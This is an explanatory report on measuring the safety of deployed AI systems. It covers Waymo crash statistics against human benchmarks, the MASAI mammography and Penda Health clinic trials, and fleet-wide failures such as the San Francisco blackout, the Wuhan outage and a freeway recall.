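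The team should pause the release and investigate after one confirmed serious injury that the system probably caused, without waiting for a statistical test. More common problems, such as disagreements or false alarms, need a statistical test that accounts for how often the team checks the data.

Suppose a hospital compares a new alarm with the old one, and there is no difference between them. A single test at the end with the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. If the hospital instead tests the data at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as it finds a significant difference, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%, because each test is another opportunity for one. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

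Statisticians correct for this by using stricter thresholds. Two common methods, each named after its inventors, give the following thresholds for five looks:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| Second | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Third | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Fifth | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall chance of a false finding | 14% | 5% | 5% |

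Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early. The O'Brien–Fleming method makes an early stop almost impossible unless the difference is enormous, but keeps the threshold for the final test close to the usual 5%. O'Brien–Fleming suits a decision to widen use, where a lucky first month shouldn't be enough. It would be a poor rule for spotting danger, because the hospital would have to carry on through a worrying first month. A team can use a strict threshold for moving forward and a looser one for pausing, since an unnecessary pause usually causes only a delay.

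Some pilots need to check the results after every patient. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allows this. The team chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, then works out after each case which of the two fits the results better, and by how much. Suppose 5% disagreement is acceptable, 10% is not, and the team wants about a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. The limits are:

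| Patients so far | Move forward if disagreements are at most | Stop if disagreements are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 12 |
| 200 | 10 | 19 |
| 300 | 17 | 26 |

If the result falls between the two limits, the team stays at the same stage. Five disagreements in 100 patients would meet Nolla's 95% target, but under this rule the physicians would keep approving every prescription until the evidence was clearer.

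A rule should also limit repeat attempts. If physicians would disagree with 8% of an AI's prescriptions in the long run, it still has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. If the company can repeat the stage with new patients until the AI passes, the chance of passing within three attempts is 45%. A company that has fixed a real fault deserves another try, but it should have to say what it changed, restart the count from zero and meet a stricter target than the one it missed.

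## Comparing a deployed system with human performance

Once people depend on a system, its developers can count real injuries and missed cancers instead of predicting them. To interpret the count, they need an estimate of what would have happened if people had done the work without the system. The two main ways to get one are historical comparisons, which compare the system's record with records of people doing the same work, and randomised trials, which assign the system to patients or staff at random.

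Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. In a historical comparison, researchers have to identify each relevant difference and correct for it. For example, a hospital that compares this winter's deaths with last winter's could credit its new sepsis alarm for a drop caused by a mild flu season.

| Possible problem | Historical comparison | Randomised trial |
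|---|---|---|
| The system gets easier cases | Researchers adjust for whatever the records contain | Chance spreads easy and hard cases across both groups |
| Conditions change over time | A risk if the records come from different years | Both groups face the same conditions |
| The two sides record harm differently | Common | Uncommon, because one team records both |
| The harm is too rare to count | Less of a problem once use is widespread | Common |

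The last problem is one reason to judge driverless taxis by historical comparison. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses, so a control group that drove 10 million miles would have only about two serious crashes.

### The counts behind Waymo's 95%

Through June 2026, Waymo's taxis had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Waymo reports this as a 95% reduction over 271.3 million rider-only miles, or 0.01 crashes per million miles instead of 0.21. The counts here are calculated from two other published figures, a difference of 55 crashes and an unrounded reduction of 94.8% (55 ÷ 0.948 is about 58), because the 0.01 rate is too heavily rounded.

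With only three crashes, the count could differ a lot from the true average by chance. The 95% Poisson interval for that average is 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or 1% to 15% of the expected 58. If the true average were below this range, three or more crashes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above, three or fewer would be equally rare. Even at the upper end of the interval, Waymo's cars would have 85% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark.

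The interval doesn't cover errors in the benchmark. If the human rate were half of Waymo's figure, the expected number would be 29 and the reduction about 90%, with an interval from 70% to 98%. The reduction would be smaller than the headline figure, but Waymo's rate would still be below the human rate.

The results for individual cities vary much more in strength:

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes recorded |
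|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |

These figures come from multiplying Waymo's rounded rates by its mileage, so the expected crashes add up to 57 instead of 58. More than half of the expected crashes are in San Francisco. Without that city, the comparison would be one crash against about 25 expected, still a large difference. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving those miles without a serious crash.

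### Making the human record comparable

American companies that run automated vehicles have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, they had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers seldom call the police about such bumps, so comparing all reported crashes would be very unfair to Waymo. Waymo focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which company reports and police records both capture better.

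NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for these crashes by about 47% (1 ÷ 0.68). Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and would have 74% fewer without it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so its 95% figure doesn't depend on the estimate.

Waymo next adjusts the human crash rate for location. Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, where Waymo does much of its driving, so it weights the human rate for each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. It can't adjust for time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark will be somewhat off if Waymo's share of night driving differs from human drivers'.

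Waymo also excludes freeway driving from both sides of the comparison. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them only in the human figures would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses. Because of this exclusion, the 95% figure does not measure how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways.

A less obvious mistake is to compare rates that count different things. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

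Researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and other organisations have collected advice on such problems in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. It recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system averages a million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

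A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and this difference is hard to remove from a comparison with human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 28% of a sample of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good reply because empty seats can't explain that reduction.

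Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and still had 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. But claims and crash reports can miss failures that don't cause a crash, such as a taxi stalling in a blackout or illegally passing a stopped school bus.

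### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The IIHS study described below allows a rough check of that claim. Human-driven vehicles in four of Waymo's cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

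Any fatal Waymo crashes are among the three counted as serious, except for cases still waiting for a police report. If all three were fatal, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have that few fatal crashes, or fewer, about 15% of the time. The figure falls to 6% if two were fatal and 2% if only one was. The data are therefore weak evidence of fewer deaths than with human drivers, and one or two crashes could change the conclusion. The count also includes crashes in which another driver was entirely at fault, so the individual reports may be more informative than the rate. Passing the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated won't settle the matter either, because their figure assumes no deaths.

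### The IIHS study

Waymo chose the benchmark, made the adjustments and published the result, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines* for IIHS, which American insurers fund. They used public crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 but handled unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

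The study started with 1,692 records, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. It then excluded events on private property, events that weren't really crashes, and those in which a person had been driving. Of the remaining 736 crashes, 159 (22%) were judged reportable, including doubtful cases. Sixty-four of these involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

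The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. Waymo's cars had 372 driverless crashes in the final sample, and counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo would match the human rate if about 203 of the 372 were reportable, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139. That seems very unlikely, because they counted doubtful crashes against Waymo. They also found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they dismissed, compared with 68% of those they firmly judged reportable. If 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes involved the police and all of those were reportable, Waymo would still have about 44% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers.

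The 68% figure is lower than Waymo's 95% mainly because it includes much milder crashes. IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with an injury and Waymo reports 82% fewer, although they used different periods and corrections. That agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone. Their results for individual cities differ much more.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
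|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin data are too limited to show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The cars had driven only 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average 1.9 reported crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. Waymo's true crash rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

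The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. There were 25 crashes against an expected 38, and the 95% interval runs from 4% to 58% fewer crashes than expected. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's figures imply a reduction of about 76%, while Waymo reports 90%. These estimates differ mainly because they use different human benchmarks. Waymo's human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27, about a fifth as high.

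Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, but IIHS compared it with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. This made the comparison harder for Waymo, because its cars drove on busier streets than the average driver did. Waymo (2025) also notes that California's police records systematically omit crashes that only damage property. Those omissions would lower the human rate for all crashes, but they can't fully explain the difference, because Los Angeles is also in California and its human rate is much higher.

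Waymo's benchmark comes closer to estimating what would happen if people drove the same streets, but it requires more modelling. The IIHS benchmark is cruder and easier for outsiders to reproduce. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis should look at both. It should also check the types of crash that matter locally, because some are still too rare in the IIHS data to judge. For example, Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists in that data, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's own, much larger dataset shows nine injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65.

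### The mileage other companies don't report

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the only company that published enough mileage data. Companies must report their crashes, but no national rule requires them to report their miles. The study counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether its cars were safer than Waymo's.

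David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The biggest obstacle is missing mileage data, but the method is also slow: the study appeared in July 2026 and covered crashes only up to the end of 2024. By mid-2026 Waymo had driven more than five times the distance the study covered, so three people can't keep reading every crash description.

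Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving. They also want the data to use the same injury categories as police, mark the most complete record of each crash, and clearly distinguish remote workers who steer the car from those who only advise it. These changes would let a researcher download the data and calculate a rate the same day.

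Since June 2025, NHTSA has generally no longer required companies to report a crash without injuries if the damage is $1,000 or less, unless their vehicle was the only one involved or hit something. Companies must therefore report a gentle bump if the robotaxi hits another car, but not if another car hits the robotaxi. The rule may help NHTSA find defects, but no records of human drivers' crashes follow it, so Waymo stopped publishing its comparison with human drivers for crashes with minor damage.

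Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without mileage data. Jang used a language model to classify crash descriptions from every company that reports, then compared the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless crashes was 19% to 56% of the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path also made up a smaller share. This method can't show whether a company crashes too often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

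Jang also found that the federal data can be easily misread. In 791 crashes the automated car was the only vehicle that needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in just 159, although the automated car was usually the one that had been hit. Operators often collect a car because it can't continue driving itself, so a tow is poor evidence of a serious crash. Filtering for crashes with no driver or operator listed is also a poor way to study driverless cars in general. It produced 455 Waymo crashes and only one other, because Cruise had listed a remote operator.

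### MASAI: AI in Swedish breast screening

Medicine is better suited to randomised trials, since a hospital can randomly assign patients to two groups and follow both. The largest trial described here is MASAI, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

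Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them exposes women to unnecessary surgery and drugs.

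The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These include cancers the screening missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

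| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, a limit fixed in advance. The top of the interval corresponds to a rate 18% higher, so the AI passed narrowly. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women could easily be chance.

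The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it partly reflects how researchers calculate sensitivity. They divide the number of cancers found by screening by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI had found its extra cancers and left the interval rate unchanged at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers. Some of these may have been harmless, and others may have been dangerous cancers caught a round early, which would lead to fewer cancers at the next screening. These results can't show how many were of each kind or whether fewer women will die.

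For a health service short of radiologists, the case for the AI is still strong. It did nearly half the reading work without increasing false alarms, and the evidence largely rules out a big rise in missed cancers. That evidence applies to an AI working with at least one radiologist, in a system that normally uses two.

MASAI's result also applies to a particular version of the software, version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of a mammography model with version 2.1 and found that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed. The newer version looks better, but its different scores could also change how many mammograms get a second reader. A hospital would need to check this before relying on MASAI's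 results.

Two other prospective studies tested different arrangements. Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD compared several ways of reading the same patients' mammograms. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, also within the study's limit. This paired design doesn't require random groups, but it can't show what would happen to women if the hospital acted on only one of the readings. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI-STREAM found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. The review that describes these studies calculates an average across them and MASAI but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

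### Penda Health: an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the officer's notes during a visit, but the officer still makes every decision. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a serious warning the officer must read before continuing.

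*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits, with about half the clinicians using the tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1's ratings of visits showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings, with 22% fewer treatment errors, so a company that relied only on the automated ratings would have overstated the gain.

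A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer might apply the AI's advice from one visit to a later visit without the tool. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

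Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because only 103 officers were randomly assigned, and they saw different numbers of patients at different clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, officers with the tool saw 329 of the 353 trial patients, while at Pipeline they saw only 90 of 675. Adjusting for this is sensible, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of any benefit.

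The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that checks notes. With similar assumptions, detecting a reduction of one-fifth would take more than 50,000 patients. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take over 100,000. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the whole trial had only 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, too few to rule out a rare harm.

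Other results help explain why better advice didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. Reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the documentation. The trial found no clear difference between the groups in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%.

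Penda already audited its clinics and gave staff regular feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned, which would make the groups more alike. The trial ran from April to July 2025 with GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. These models might give better advice, but Penda would need another trial to find out whether its officers would follow it and whether their patients would recover more often.

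## What changes when thousands of copies are in use

Most of the tests described so far examine one copy of a system at a time, such as one car approaching a junction. Even Waymo's crash rate over 271 million miles is an average of separate journeys. A fleet can do well on all these measures and still fail as a whole, because its copies run the same software and depend on the same staff and networks.

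### Why tests of one copy don't describe a fleet

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles driving more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A situation that arises once in a million miles would come up about once in 14 years for one of those cars but about four times a week across the fleet, so the company needs a routine for handling it.

Many copies may also fail at once because they share a weakness or depend on the same thing, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stops unexpectedly on one day in 1,000. If the stops are unrelated, about one car stops each day, and the chance of ten or more stopping on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If every stop comes from a fault in a shared server, the whole fleet stops on one day in 1,000 and no cars stop on the other days. The failure rate per car is the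 same in both cases, but a fleet-wide stop could gridlock a city, while a tow truck could deal with the unrelated stops.

Human backup changes with scale too. A safety driver in a test car watches only that car. After release, a small remote team typically serves the whole fleet, so a car that needs help may have to wait behind hundreds of others.

Growth also brings new streets, weather and passengers. Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for as the company expands to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Procedures that worked for a small fleet can stay in place after the fleet has outgrown them, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

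### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Company and city records give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
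| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of robotaxi problems |

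Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Staff usually reply promptly, but that evening they fell behind, and some cars sat at junctions until someone reached their request. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and said afterwards that it was refining them to match its current scale.

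A test with one car, one dark traffic signal and an idle remote assistant would probably have revealed no problem. The car would have stopped, sent a request, received an answer and driven on.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' phone connections. Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing fits his explanation, since the cars coped for about five hours and got stuck in large numbers only when requests surged. Poor phone coverage may still have added to the delays.

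In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Only 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so the average was nearly two stops per vehicle. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" when it described a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026, but that figure counts stoppages rather than vehicles.

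The 1,593 stops are also a poor measure of the harm. Waymo says some had other causes, such as congestion, and a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA says staff or first responders had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and Waymo says its retrievals included cars parked out of the way. The most useful figure would have been how long the disabled cars blocked traffic, but Waymo declined to give it to the supervisors.

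In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the robotaxis' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

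Waymo's hotline for emergency services was a second shared resource that ran out of capacity. During the blackout, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same weakness had appeared during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. An operator that treated those calls as a failed test could have fixed the hotline before the blackout six months later.

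Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo told the supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It didn't say when it would have more staff to respond.

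### How a queue of requests gets out of control

A remote team can seem well staffed and then fail within minutes. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 makes one request every five hours on average, for a total of 200 requests an hour, and each request takes an average of one minute. One person can handle 60 requests an hour, so five people can handle 300. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary as queueing models usually assume, about a third of requests have to wait, and those wait an average of 36 seconds.

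Then a blackout raises the rate to three requests per vehicle per hour. Demand is now 3,000 an hour against a capacity of 300, so the queue starts growing by 2,700 an hour. It can't keep growing at that speed, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If W cars are waiting, the other 1,000 − W make 3 × (1,000 − W) requests an hour and staff clear 300, so the queue grows by 2,700 − 3W an hour. After t hours, the number waiting is:

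> W = 900 × (1 − e^(−3t))

| Minutes after the surge begins | Cars waiting |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 350 |
| 20 | 570 |
| 55 | 840 |

The queue levels off at 900 cars, because the 100 still moving make exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. By then a car joining the queue waits three hours. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. To keep the queue below 100, the operator of this imaginary fleet would have less than two and a half minutes to act. Managers can't meet and decide that quickly, so the first response has to be automatic.

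The same arithmetic gives a load test. The team first works out the request rate at which demand equals capacity:

> breaking point = (60 × staff on duty) ÷ (vehicles × minutes per request)

The breaking point here is (60 × 5) ÷ (1,000 × 1), or 0.3 requests per vehicle per hour, only 50% above the normal rate. If harder questions made each request take two minutes, the breaking point would fall to 0.15 and the queue would grow even at the normal rate. Doubling the fleet without hiring anyone would have the same effect.

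The team then sends simulated requests to its real staff and software at the highest rate it has ever recorded, and at several times that rate. The requests should come from the same few streets, as they would in a blackout, and some staff should be absent. The team can set pass marks in advance, for example that staff answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds and that no car waits more than two minutes in a traffic lane. Above the breaking point, no team can meet the first mark, so the test has to show that the cars switch to a behaviour that doesn't need an answer, such as crossing with extra caution or parking before they reach the junction.

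Outsiders can't do this calculation for real companies. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If each request took one minute, they could handle 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour. But outsiders don't know how often vehicles request help, either normally or in a blackout, and some of the 70 also deal with crashes and emergency services. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

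### When a fleet loses its connection

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours after the car stopped on an elevated ring road and customer service didn't answer. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

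The cause is less certain than in San Francisco. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped the cars where they were. It cites no official finding.

If that account is right, the Wuhan cars couldn't reach their support system, while the San Francisco cars could reach theirs but had to queue. Stopping is often the safest choice for a single car in trouble, but a hundred cars stopping on main roads in one evening are dangerous to their passengers and to everyone behind them. A team that tests a fallback on one car also needs to ask what would happen if every car used it at once.

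### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025, according to askhoma's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. The company's record on city streets didn't cover this new operating condition.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said that in some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

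Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. An estimated 100% of them had the defect, according to the report. Every car had the same software, so any of them could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. A defect in a conventional car part, by contrast, might affect only one bad batch.

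The 13 events happened on only three days, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as 13 independent failures. The number of different closures the fleet had passed correctly would be more informative than its freeway mileage.

The May events also show that a fix based on the failures already seen can miss variants of them. Cars had driven past ramp signs in Phoenix, and a month later others entered a closed lane in a different way. Before lifting a restriction, a team can look for such variants by testing closures with missing signs, moved cones, night work and a second hazard that pushes the car towards the closed lane.

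An advantage of shared software is that every copy can be fixed quickly. Waymo began installing its remedy on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Correcting a bad habit in 3,871 human drivers would take far longer. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, which is useful but adds to the load on a shared team.

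### Shared models and suppliers in infrastructure

Power and water companies may depend on the same AI supplier without knowing it, whereas a robotaxi company owns its fleet and can see all of it. Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI for critical infrastructure is concentrated in a handful of companies, as cloud computing already is. Thapa and colleagues trace the dependence further, through training data, model weights, software libraries, hardware and update channels. A fault in any of these could affect organisations that have no physical connection to each other, so a map of power lines and pipes wouldn't show the risk.

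Buying a backup from another supplier helps less if both suppliers can be taken down by the same outage. Suppose a utility uses two AI services, each unavailable 0.1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for about 30 seconds a year. If 5% of each service's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both use, that rises to about 26 minutes a year, about 50 times as long. Reliability engineers call that 5% the beta factor. The utility can estimate it only if its suppliers disclose what they depend on, so Thapa and colleagues recommend an inventory of each AI product's components.

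Systems can also depend on each other. The grid increasingly uses AI, which needs data centres, electricity and telecommunications. A tool that helps restore power after a blackout is no use if the blackout has also shut down its data centre. On a smaller scale, the San Francisco blackout that knocked out traffic signals also cut power to some of the facilities where Waymo could have sent its cars. Pendleton and colleagues add that as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in.

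These warnings are plausible, but the evidence for them varies:

| Failure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Too many cars ask the same remote staff for help | Documented in San Francisco by company and city records |
| A lost connection stops many cars at once | The stoppage in Wuhan is documented, but its cause is not officially confirmed |
| Every copy has the same software defect | Documented in the construction-zone recall |
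| A cloud outage disrupts many organisations | It has happened several times, according to Pendleton and colleagues, though these were not necessarily failures of AI |
| A shared AI model gives several utilities the same bad advice | A forecast |
| An AI error in one utility spreads to other infrastructure | A forecast, which Thapa and colleagues illustrate with an imagined power-grid incident |

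The forecasts still deserve attention, because waiting for a documented case would mean waiting for a serious outage. Nobody can yet put a reliable probability on the two forecast failures, but a utility can reduce the damage they would do, however likely they turn out to be. Thapa and colleagues suggest "bounded deployment", which means restricting what the AI can control and connect to, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping a way to undo them.

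### Testing the whole fleet

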